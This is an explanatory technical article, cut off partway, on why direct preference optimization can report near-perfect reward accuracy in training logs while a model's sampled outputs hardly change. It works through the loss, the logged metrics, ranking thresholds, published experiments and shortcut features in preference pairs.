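# Why DPO can reach near-perfect preference accuracy while the model's outputs stay the same

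## What DPO trains and what its accuracy figure counts

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that takes less compute. In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on human judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the language model generates no text during training. Developers adopted DPO widely, and *Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Lambert) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with it or a variant of it. It remains in use in 2026, partly because it takes little compute and works in domains where no program can check an answer (Curci,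 Simonazzi et al., 2026, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*).

Suppose a team has a model that summarises company reports and sometimes includes a figure that the report does not contain. The team collects two thousand reports and, for each one, a clean summary (the "chosen" response) and a summary with an invented figure (the "rejected" response). A prompt and its two responses make a preference pair. Within about the first hundred training steps, the "accuracy" in the training log climbs from zero to above 95% and stays there. But when the team runs the trained model on new reports, the target error rate, meaning the share of freshly sampled outputs that contain the error, has hardly changed.

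The example is invented, but Curci and colleagues found a related pattern on public benchmarks, where one way of building pairs gave higher training accuracy than another but a worse model. Such a gap has four possible explanations, all of which depend on exactly what the accuracy figure counts, and more than one can apply to the same run. The figure records a relative shift, which may be too small to change what the model outputs. Features unrelated to the error may distinguish the two responses. The pairs may consist of text the model would not write. Probability may also move to responses outside the pairs.

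### From token probabilities to a written response

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

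$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the usual name for the model in training when it is treated as a probability distribution over responses. The probability of any single response is very small. A 200-token response with a probability of 0.8 at each token has a log-probability of about −44.6, which is a probability of roughly 4 in $10^{20}$, so nobody expects to see that exact response again, however good it is. Differences between log-probabilities are more useful to compare, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

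To produce a response by sampling, the software draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the distribution before each draw. At temperature zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. In both cases, each new token depends on the tokens the model has already produced. To score a finished text, the software instead feeds in the whole text and reads off the probability of each token given the tokens that precede it in that text. It draws no tokens, so an early mistake by the model can't affect later predictions.

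### The loss and where it comes from

RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward $r(x,y)$ without straying far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big( r(x,y) \big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. The notation $y \sim \pi$ means that the responses come from the policy itself, so RLHF has to sample from it.

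The problem has a known solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \left( \log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But DPO does not need it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. If one then puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the optimal policy and maximises the likelihood of the labels, the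 result is the DPO loss, with $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

The first log-ratio is the change in the log-probability of the chosen response since training began, and the second is the same change for the rejected response. Beta scales both. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns their difference into the modelled probability that the chosen response is preferred, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small. The expectation is over a fixed dataset, whereas in the RLHF objective it is over the policy's own responses.

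DPO's equivalence with reward maximisation holds only at the optimum, which is reached with enough pairs from people whose preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. A run that stops after a few hundred steps may be far from it. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it doesn't change if both fall by the same amount.

The DPO gradient raises the log-probability of each pair's chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how badly the policy currently orders the two. The weight starts at beta/2 and shrinks as the ordering improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

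### Reward, margin and two kinds of accuracy

The quantity inside the loss has a name of its own. The implicit reward of a response is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and the reward margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

$$m = \hat r_\theta(x,y^+) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^-)$$

The "accuracy" in a DPO training log is reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, $m > 0$. Beta is positive, so it scales the margins without changing their signs, and a given policy has the same accuracy at any beta.

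Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguish this from ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which

$$\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) > \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

Ranking accuracy leaves out the reference model and counts a pair as correct when the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose the reference model's log-probabilities are −60 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one, and after some training the policy's are −59 and −51. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.2, so the pair counts towards reward accuracy. But ranking accuracy counts it as wrong, because the rejected response is still about 3,000 times as probable as the chosen one, down from about 22,000 times before training.

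Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more important measure in practice, because people sample from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference model. But they do not recommend it as a measure of quality either. They note that a model could classify the preference data very well and still write poor text.

Some trainers, including the one Curci and colleagues used, divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response before subtracting. This can change whether a pair counts as correct. If the chosen response has gained 1.0 in log-probability over 100 tokens and the rejected response 1.5 over 300, the standard margin is negative but the length-normalised margin is positive. Accuracy figures from the two kinds of run are therefore not directly comparable.

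### Why the figure can rise so early

At step 0, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio and every margin is zero. Every pair therefore has the same loss, $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.693. A pair's loss falls as its margin grows, so the pair counts as accurate whenever its loss is below 0.693, however slightly.

| Reward margin | Loss of the pair | Relative log-probability shift at beta 0.1 | Accurate? |
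|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.744 | −1 | no |
| 0 (step 0) | 0.693 | 0 | no |
| 0.001 | 0.6926 | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0.313 | 10 | yes |
| 5 | 0.007 | 50 | yes |

The pair in the row with a margin of 0.001 adds as much to the accuracy as a pair with a margin of 5, even though the odds moved in favour of the chosen response by only one per cent in the first and by a factor of more than $10^{21}$ in the second.

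All the pairs thus begin exactly on the threshold, which makes the early climb much less impressive than it looks. For a single pair, any small gradient step that lowers the loss at all also carries the pair across the line. In a batch some pairs can lose while others gain, but if the pairs all differ in the same respect, as they do when a team builds them around one error, a single direction of change will serve nearly all of them. An accuracy of 100% is compatible with an average loss of 0.692. (An average loss below 0.693, for its part, does not mean that every pair is accurate, since a few large margins can outweigh many slightly negative ones.)

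### What a standard trainer logs

Much DPO training uses TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face. By default, its trainer sets beta to 0.1 and uses the initial policy as the reference model. The library's *DPO Trainer* documentation page defines the main logged quantities as follows.

| Name in the log | What it records |
|---|---|
| `rewards/chosen` | average implicit reward of the chosen responses |
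| `rewards/rejected` | average implicit reward of the rejected responses |
| `rewards/margins` | average reward margin |
| `rewards/accuracies` | share of pairs whose chosen response has the higher implicit reward |
| `logps/chosen`, `logps/rejected` | average log-probability under the policy of the chosen and the rejected responses |

Accuracy counts a pair only if the chosen reward is higher, so ties don't count and the first reading is zero, not the 50% one might expect from chance. The log does not include ranking accuracy, which can't be calculated from the averaged log-probabilities because it requires comparing the responses in each pair. The log does include `mean_token_accuracy`, which is easy to confuse with reward accuracy. It is the share of positions at which the model's most probable next token matches the token in the chosen response. This metric also scores the model on text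 it didn't write, though it sounds closer to generation, because the model receives the chosen text up to each position as input.

The sign of the chosen reward can be more useful than the accuracy. A negative chosen reward means that the policy gives the chosen responses less probability, on average, than the reference model did, which can happen even when accuracy is close to 100%. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations, varying beta, learning rate and number of steps, on a benchmark of tool-using agents. In that comparison, a positive chosen reward was a better guide to which checkpoint to keep than the margin or the accuracy. This evidence comes from one agent and one benchmark, but it is consistent with the algebra.

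Everything in the table comes from supplied text. For each pair, the trainer needs four numbers: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy, and the same two under the reference model. Lambert prints the code, which subtracts these numbers, multiplies by beta and applies the logistic function. The model never writes a response. Because the texts are fixed, a team can compute all the reference log-probabilities once, before training, and then remove the reference model from memory.

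The trainer scores held-out pairs in the same way as training pairs, so accuracy on them has the same limitation. It can show that the shift in probability carries over to pairs outside the training set, though TRL doesn't run this check by default. In the company reports example, the logged accuracy can approach 100% on both sets before anyone has read a summary written by the trained model.

### How the original paper judged success

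Rafailov and colleagues described the DPO update as one that "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred responses", which is close to what the logged accuracy figure counts. They also claimed that DPO was stable and computationally light, that it controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF), and that it matched or improved on PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. They based these claims on samples from the trained models, not on accuracy.

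In the sentiment experiment, the model continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Every 100 steps during 22 training runs with the competing methods, the researchers generated text from test prompts and measured both the reward and the distance from the reference model. DPO reached the highest reward at every distance. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used a win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. DPO's win rate was about 61% at temperature zero, compared with 57% for PPO at its best temperature. In a separate study, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with the judges about as often as they agreed with one another.

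These results come from models of at most 6 billion parameters, trained with a procedure that not every later user has followed. In the paper's pipeline, the reference model generates both responses in a pair, and people then label them. When Rafailov and colleagues had to use a public dataset with responses from another model, they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. Because they sampled from the model at successive points in training, they could see that the win rate in the dialogue experiment fell slightly late in the run, and they asked whether this was a case of over-optimising the reward.

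## First explanation: accuracy records a relative shift too small to change what is sampled

A pair counts as accurate as soon as its margin rises above zero, but the model's text changes only when its probabilities move far enough to alter which tokens are sampled. On the first explanation, training has moved the model in the right direction, but not far enough to change much of what it writes. The pairs may be fine, and the model may have learned the distinction they teach.

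### One token

Suppose the model is partway through a summary and the next token is a revenue figure. It gives a wrong figure a probability of 0.95, the correct figure 0.04 and all other tokens together 0.01. In the preference pair, the chosen summary has the correct figure here and the rejected summary has that wrong figure. For now, we can ignore the rest of both summaries.

Training then raises the log-odds of the correct figure against the wrong one by 1 nat (the unit for differences between natural logarithms), so the odds go from 0.042 to 0.114. If the other tokens keep their combined probability of 0.01, the wrong figure now has a probability of about 0.89 and the correct one about 0.10.

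With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.644, and accuracy on this pair is 100%. Greedy decoding still writes the wrong figure every time. Sampling at temperature 1 produces it in 89 summaries out of 100, down from 95 before training. A team that reads 50 summaries before training and 50 after would expect 47 or 48 errors before and 44 or 45 after, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Lower temperatures make the shift even harder to see. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so the wrong figure still appears nearly 99% of the time after training.

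| Shift (nats) | Probability of wrong figure | Probability of correct figure | Margin at beta 0.1 | Loss | Accurate? | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.693 | no | wrong |
| 0.01 | 0.950 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.693 | yes | wrong |
| 1 | 0.888 | 0.102 | 0.1 | 0.644 | yes | wrong |
| 3.2 | 0.487 | 0.503 | 0.32 | 0.546 | yes | correct |
| 6.1 | 0.050 | 0.940 | 0.61 | 0.434 | yes | correct |

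The greedy output changes at a shift of about 3.17 nats, which is ln(0.95/0.04). This threshold depends only on how strongly the model preferred the wrong figure before training, and reward accuracy does not reflect it. The accuracy is the same in the last four rows, although the error rate ranges from 95% to 5%.

### Two hundred tokens

Real responses are longer, and their margins add up over all their tokens. If a chosen and a rejected response have 200 tokens each, and the log-ratio between them moves by only 0.005 nats at each position, the total is again 1 nat. The margin is therefore 0.1, the loss 0.644 and the accuracy 100%, as before. But a shift of 0.005 nats barely changes the token probabilities at any one position. With the probabilities of the revenue example, the wrong token would go from 0.95 to 0.9498. If every position behaved like that one, and the team sampled before and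 after training with the same random numbers, about 96 outputs in 100 would match token for token.

The two cases look the same in the log, which records only the sum. If a clean summary of a company report and its counterpart share every word up to the invented figure, those words cancel out of the margin, because the model assigns them the same probabilities in both. The margin then comes only from the figure and the words after it, which the model scores in slightly different contexts. A nat of margin would lower the error rate by several points if it came entirely from the figure, but nobody would notice it if it were spread over the hundred or so words that follow.

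The average margin is more informative than the accuracy here. Dividing it by beta gives the average shift in nats. A margin of 0.1 means a shift of 1 nat at a beta of 0.1 and 10 nats at a beta of 0.01, so margins from runs with different betas are comparable only after this division.

### How low the loss must go to reverse a ranking

For whole responses, the counterpart of the 3.17 nats is the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response:

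$$c = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}$$

A positive $c$ means that the model started out with the pair in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues used this quantity to work out how low the DPO loss must go before the policy itself ranks the pair correctly. They rewrote the loss of a single pair as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)} + c \right) \right)$$

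When the policy gives both responses the same probability, the first term in the inner bracket is zero and the loss equals $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The loss falls as that term rises. So the policy ranks the pair correctly (counting a tie as correct) if and only if

$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

This is their Theorem 4.1. Reward accuracy requires only a loss below 0.693, whatever the value of $c$. With beta at 0.1 the two requirements separate quickly:

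| $c$ (nats) | How many times more probable the rejected response was at the start | Loss that suffices for reward accuracy | Loss needed for a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 150 | below 0.693 | 0.474 |
| 20 | about 500 million | below 0.693 | 0.127 |
| 50 | about $5 \times 10^{21}$ | below 0.693 | 0.0067 |

The extreme ratios in the second column are ordinary for texts of any length. Chen and colleagues list a pair from a conversation about VPN services among those that are hard to learn. The user has just said that they will check a review site. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected response is "You're welcome." For this pair $c$ is 457.6. At a beta of 0.1, the loss would have to fall to around $10^{-20}$ before the ranking reversed. After training, the average loss over three runs was 3.05, higher than at the start.

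As that pair suggests, much of $c$ can come from length. Chen and colleagues note that the hard pairs are substantially longer than the easy ones and that the easy ones have clearer labels. But if two summaries differ only by a single error, such as one wrong figure, they have nearly the same length, and their $c$ may be only a few nats, closer to the 3.17 of the revenue example than to 457. The loss required for such a pair is then around 0.5, which a normal run can reach. The theorem therefore matters most for general preference data and less for closely matched pairs.

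If the reference model already ranks a pair correctly, $c$ is negative and the threshold is above 0.693. Training can then narrow the log-probability gap between the two responses, so that the logged accuracy counts the pair as wrong even though the model still ranks it correctly.

Other losses have a similar limit. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, trains the model to shift the log-ratio of every pair by a fixed amount. Chen and colleagues show that if $c$ is larger than this amount, a model that fits the IPO loss perfectly will still rank the pair wrongly.

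### How often training reverses a ranking

The theorem gives the size of the change needed to reverse a ranking, and Chen and colleagues also measured how often training achieves it. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO, using three random seeds for each, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human judgments about chatbot responses. In the run they present in most detail, they trained Pythia 2.8B for five passes through the data. They followed 1,000 of the training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly and whether the current policy did.

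The loss fell steadily, and the margins grew for every group except the pairs that the model went from ranking correctly to ranking incorrectly. But when validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked incorrectly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that point, when the model was already overfitting. Most of the reduction in loss by then came from larger margins on pairs the model had ranked correctly all along.

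In this experiment, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which a careful team would keep, ranked nearly all the training pairs in the same order as the model had before DPO training. The evidence comes from one dataset, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and from models that were modest even by 2024 standards.

Chen and colleagues found much the same in models that other groups had released. Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tülu 2 DPO 7B and Zephyr 7B DPO all had ranking accuracy below 60% on the validation splits of common preference datasets. On the HH-RLHF test split, they scored between 46% and 53%, where guessing would give 50%. The lower figures use raw probabilities and the higher ones correct for length. Accuracy reached about 95% on one synthetic dataset, but models without any preference training did nearly as well there.

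The figures can't show how well each model fitted its own training pairs, because the training data for many of these models is undocumented. Two of the models can be compared before and after DPO, because their developers also released the pre-DPO versions. On the Alpaca Farm validation set, Zephyr's raw ranking accuracy went from 41.5% to 42.1% and Tülu's from 41.9% to 42.1%, so DPO caused little net change in the number of pairs ranked correctly.

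One might suspect that the DPO objective simply doesn't ask for correct rankings. It mostly does. Chen and colleagues derived what a perfectly optimised policy would look like when a proportion $\alpha$ of human raters prefers the chosen response:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \left( \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

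If three out of four raters prefer the chosen response and beta is 0.1, the last factor is 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000. This is a shift of 11 nats, enough to reverse any pair with $c$ below 11. On Alpaca Farm, where several people had judged each pair, the perfect policy's median ranking accuracy over a range of betas would be between 93% and 99%. The four released models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. Real training therefore stops far short of the optimum, as we would expect from the first explanation.

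*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in three reference models based on Llama 3 8B, using starting log-ratios computed on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of model responses rated by GPT-4. Better reference models put fewer pairs in the wrong order, but even the best, which had already been through preference training, put about 45% of them in the wrong order.

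### Why a correct ranking may still change nothing

Even reversing a pair's ranking may not visibly change the model's outputs, because the two responses are a tiny part of what the model could write. If training swapped the log-probabilities of −60 and −50 in the earlier pair, ranking accuracy on that pair would go from 0% to 100%, but the team would still almost certainly never see either response in its samples.

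The outputs the team sees depend on all the other summaries the model could write, with and without invented figures. DPO can affect those only if the shift carries over from the trained responses to similar ones. It might carry over badly. But even if it carries over perfectly, so that every response without invented figures becomes more likely relative to every response with them, there is a proof that the outputs may hardly change.

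### A perfect judge that cannot write the answer

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to produce them. The paper examines why a language model's implicit rewards are often less accurate on new responses than a separate reward model. One suggestion in the literature was that the implicit reward model has a harder task because the same model also writes the text, and so must learn to produce good responses in order to recognise them.

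Their result concerns tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it gives every correct response a reward at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect response to the same prompt. This is a much stronger property than high accuracy on a dataset, because it covers every possible response. Such a model would score 100% on any set of correctly labelled pairs from the task.

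Theorem 1 says that a policy's implicit reward can have this property even if

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \;\le\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x) \cdot \exp(\delta / \beta)$$

for every prompt. In other words, the model's chance of producing a correct response need not grow by more than a fixed factor. The proof builds such a policy directly. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, leave the incorrect ones alone, and divide everything by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one. The implicit reward of each correct response is now exactly $\delta$ higher than that of each incorrect one. The constant is greater than one, so no correct response has gained more than the factor $\exp(\delta/\beta)$.

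Suppose the reference model gets a hard problem right once in a million attempts, and beta is 0.1. With $\delta$ at 0.1, the factor is $e$, about 2.7, so the new model succeeds about 2.7 times in a million. Its preference accuracy on this problem is 100%, but a thousand samples would almost certainly all be wrong. With $\delta$ at 1, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the success rate rises to about 2.2%, so most samples are still wrong.

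This result shows that such a model can exist, but does not establish whether DPO training will produce one. A model could satisfy the same definition and produce many more correct responses, because $\delta$ is only the smallest gap between a correct and an incorrect response, and most gaps may be larger.

Razin and colleagues extend the argument to problems of growing size. They call a model an efficient generator if its chance of a correct response shrinks no faster than a polynomial in the length of the prompt, so that a manageable number of samples will usually contain a correct one. If the reference model is not an efficient generator, a policy can be a verifier without being an efficient generator, because multiplying the chance of a correct response by a fixed factor does not change how fast it shrinks.

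The definition also sets a lower limit on how much the odds of a correct response rise, which matters for teams whose error is less persistent. If the reward of every correct response exceeds that of every incorrect one by at least $\delta$, those odds must rise by a factor of at least $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. The policy in the proof raises them by exactly this factor, and the table shows the effect from three starting points with $\beta = 0.1$.

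| Chance of a correct response before training | After, with $\delta$ = 0.1 | After, with $\delta$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 70% | 86% | above 99.9% |

Suppose the company reports model invented a figure in 30% of its summaries before DPO. A margin of 0.1 that carried over to all possible summaries would cut that error rate to about 14%, and the team would notice. So if the logged margins are about that size and the error rate has barely moved, the shift has probably not carried over to the summaries the model writes, and one of the other explanations must apply. The size of the shift can explain the unchanged outputs on its own in two situations: the margins are tiny (at 0.001, the same calculation gives an error rate of 29.8%), or the model almost never avoided the error before training.

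### The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment

Razin and colleagues tested their claim on the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route against the list of connections is easy, but no known method quickly finds a valid one in every large network.

They generated 1,000 networks for training and 200 for testing, each with ten points. To guarantee a solution, they first drew a random route through all the points, then added each remaining connection with probability 0.2. The prompt listed the points and connections, and both responses listed the ten points in some order. That order formed a valid cycle in the chosen response but not in the rejected one.

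They then trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, on these pairs for 15 passes, with beta at 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The loss was the standard one on implicit rewards, so this was effectively DPO. Afterwards they measured accuracy on both sets and sampled one response per prompt at temperature 1.

| Measure | Result (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1 |
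| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated, training and test prompts | 0 |

A separate reward model trained on the same pairs reached a test accuracy of 0.980, so the implicit one was slightly more accurate. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with higher and lower learning rates, with betas of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1, and with networks of eight and twelve points.

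Preference accuracy was almost perfect even on networks the model had never seen, so memorised training pairs can't explain it. Yet the model did not write a single correct answer. Someone who looked only at the training log would have thought the model had solved the task.

The experiment is less conclusive about the cause. If a network has only one valid cycle, there are 20 ways to write it down (ten starting points and two directions) among about 3.6 million orderings of ten points. A random ordering is therefore correct about once in 181,000 tries, though extra connections can add cycles and improve those odds somewhat. With one sample for each of 1,200 prompts, the researchers would probably have seen no correct answers even if training had made them ten times as likely. Zero successes are therefore compatible with a real but small improvement, as the theorem allows, and also with a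 model that rarely writes a list of ten distinct points at all.

The low beta raises a further doubt, because at 0.01 even a margin of 0.1 corresponds to 10 nats, or a factor of 22,000. If the model had started from odds of one in 181,000 and gained that much on every valid cycle relative to every other text, it would have solved about one network in ten. So either the margins were very small or, more likely, the model's accurate ranking did not extend to all the texts it could have produced. The second possibility fits the main finding of Razin and colleagues, who conclude that implicit rewards rely heavily on the particular tokens in a response.

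### Would longer training close the gap?

If the only problem is that the shift is too small, more training should fix it. Accuracy reaches its ceiling early, but the loss can keep falling, and every further step enlarges the margins. In the revenue example, a shift of 1 nat leaves the error at 89%, but a shift of 6.1 nats reduces it to 5%.

This is a good reply for easy pairs. At a margin of 0.1, the DPO gradient still has about 95% of its initial weight, so accuracy that looks perfect is not a good reason to stop training there. A team that finds small margins and an unchanged error rate should train for longer or raise the learning rate before looking for a more unusual explanation.

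The reply is weaker for pairs whose rejected response starts out much more likely than the preferred one, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyzes the update for a simplified policy that reweights the reference model's responses according to a fixed set of features. Each step on a pair moves the weights along the difference between the two responses' features, by an amount proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's current margin. If training takes many small steps on a single pair, the number of steps needed to raise the margin from 0 to $m$ is therefore proportional to $m + e^m - 1$.

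At a beta of 0.1, a pair with $c$ = 5 needs a margin of 0.5 before its ranking reverses, which takes about six times as many steps as reaching a margin of 0.1. A pair with $c$ = 20 takes about 40 times as many, and a pair with $c$ = 50 more than 700 times. Real runs differ because training on one pair can also raise the margins of pairs that share a feature with it, and because most optimisers rescale their steps. Still, doubling the length of the run is unlikely to reverse the hardest pairs.

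Yuan and colleagues call this fading "premature satisfaction". In their example, beta is 1, and the rejected response's log-probability is higher than the chosen response's by 3 nats under the reference model and by 1 nat under the policy. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but the weight on the pair's gradient has already dropped from 0.5 to about 0.12. At a beta of 0.1, the same 2-nat shift would leave the weight at 0.45, so the effect depends on how large $c$ is compared with 1/beta.

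Their method, HyPO, changes one term in the DPO loss. When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, HyPO treats the reference as neutral, so the loss keeps pushing until the policy itself prefers the chosen response. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a judge model compares a model's outputs with a baseline's. If stronger pressure on these pairs improves what the model writes, then weak pressure was part of the problem. But a higher general win rate is only indirect evidence that a particular flaw has become less frequent.

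*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite. Weighting the DPO loss toward pairs the model ranked incorrectly gave worse results than plain DPO. Reducing the weight on those pairs, and so putting relatively more on the ones it ranked correctly, gave better results. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, this change raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.2% to 54.7%.

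The two groups define a wrong pair differently, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues call a pair wrong when its reward margin is negative, meaning that the chosen response has become less likely relative to the rejected one since training began. Many such pairs may be mislabelled or too hard for the model, and giving them more weight could well do harm. Yuan and colleagues call a pair wrong when the reference model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one, and many of these pairs have positive margins and are logged as accurate. The comparison in *FocalPO* is also uneven, since the version that favoured wrong pairs changed the weights far more than the other version did. Neither result shows that extra training steps on an unchanged DPO loss would help.

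Chen and colleagues test that more directly, and their results are discouraging. Most of the reversals in their Pythia run came after the validation loss had started to rise, and in a separate comparison the win rate fell late in training while ranking accuracy kept improving. Longer training did produce the larger shifts, but the model got worse on other measures.

A larger margin also doesn't show which probabilities changed. A pair's margin grows if the correct figure becomes more likely, but it also grows if the preferred wording around the figure becomes more likely or the rejected summary becomes less likely. A run with an average margin of 5 at a beta of 0.1 has widened the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected summaries by 50 nats on average, relative to the reference model. If its outputs still contain the error as often as before, the shift was large enough and the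 problem has another cause.

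## Second explanation: the pairs can be told apart by features unrelated to the error

A large margin shows that the model has learned some difference between the chosen and rejected responses, but not which one. Under the second explanation, the responses differ in length, formatting or authorship as well as in the error, and the model has lowered the loss by learning those differences instead. Such a difference is called a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label but isn't the quality the team wants to teach.

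Suppose the team with the company reports took its clean summaries from a strong model that puts key figures in bold, and its flawed summaries from a weak model that never uses bold. To learn the intended lesson, the model being trained has to compare each figure with the report, and the wrong figure is different in every pair, whereas the bold marker is always the same token. If training makes each marker 1 nat more likely and a chosen summary has ten of them, that summary gains 10 nats from the markers alone. At a beta of 0.1, this gives a margin of about 1 and a loss of about 0.313. If the same happens in every pair, accuracy is 100%, but the model may still invent figures as often as before.

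Held-out pairs from the same two models don't reveal the problem, because the bold markers separate those pairs too. The trained model will probably use more bold text, but the target error rate stays the same.

### When two models write all the pairs

Developers often take both responses in a pair from models other than the one being trained. Usually, many models answer each prompt and a language model judge ranks the answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed a cheaper method that uses no judge. It takes responses from two models of different sizes in the same family and labels the larger model's response as chosen. Each label therefore depends only on which model wrote the response. Curci and colleagues worked out how this affects shortcut features.

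They treat a feature $f$ as a property that a response either has ($f=1$) or lacks ($f=0$), such as the use of bold text. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which someone could pick out the chosen response by looking at that feature alone, guessing whenever both responses have it or both lack it:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y^+) > f(y^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(f(y^+) = f(y^-)\big)$$

Let $p_c$ be the rate at which the larger model's responses show the feature and $p_r$ the rate for the smaller model's. If the two models write independently, the chosen response alone has the feature in a share $p_c(1-p_r)$ of the pairs, both have it in $p_c p_r$, and neither has it in $(1-p_c)(1-p_r)$. So

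$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If the smaller model shows the feature more often, one simply reverses the rule and picks the response without it. This gives Proposition 1:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the accuracy is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The four possible cases add up as follows.

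| Chosen response in bold? | Rejected response in bold? | Share of pairs | Share guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| yes | yes | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| no | no | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| no | yes | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Total** | | 1.00 | 0.90 |

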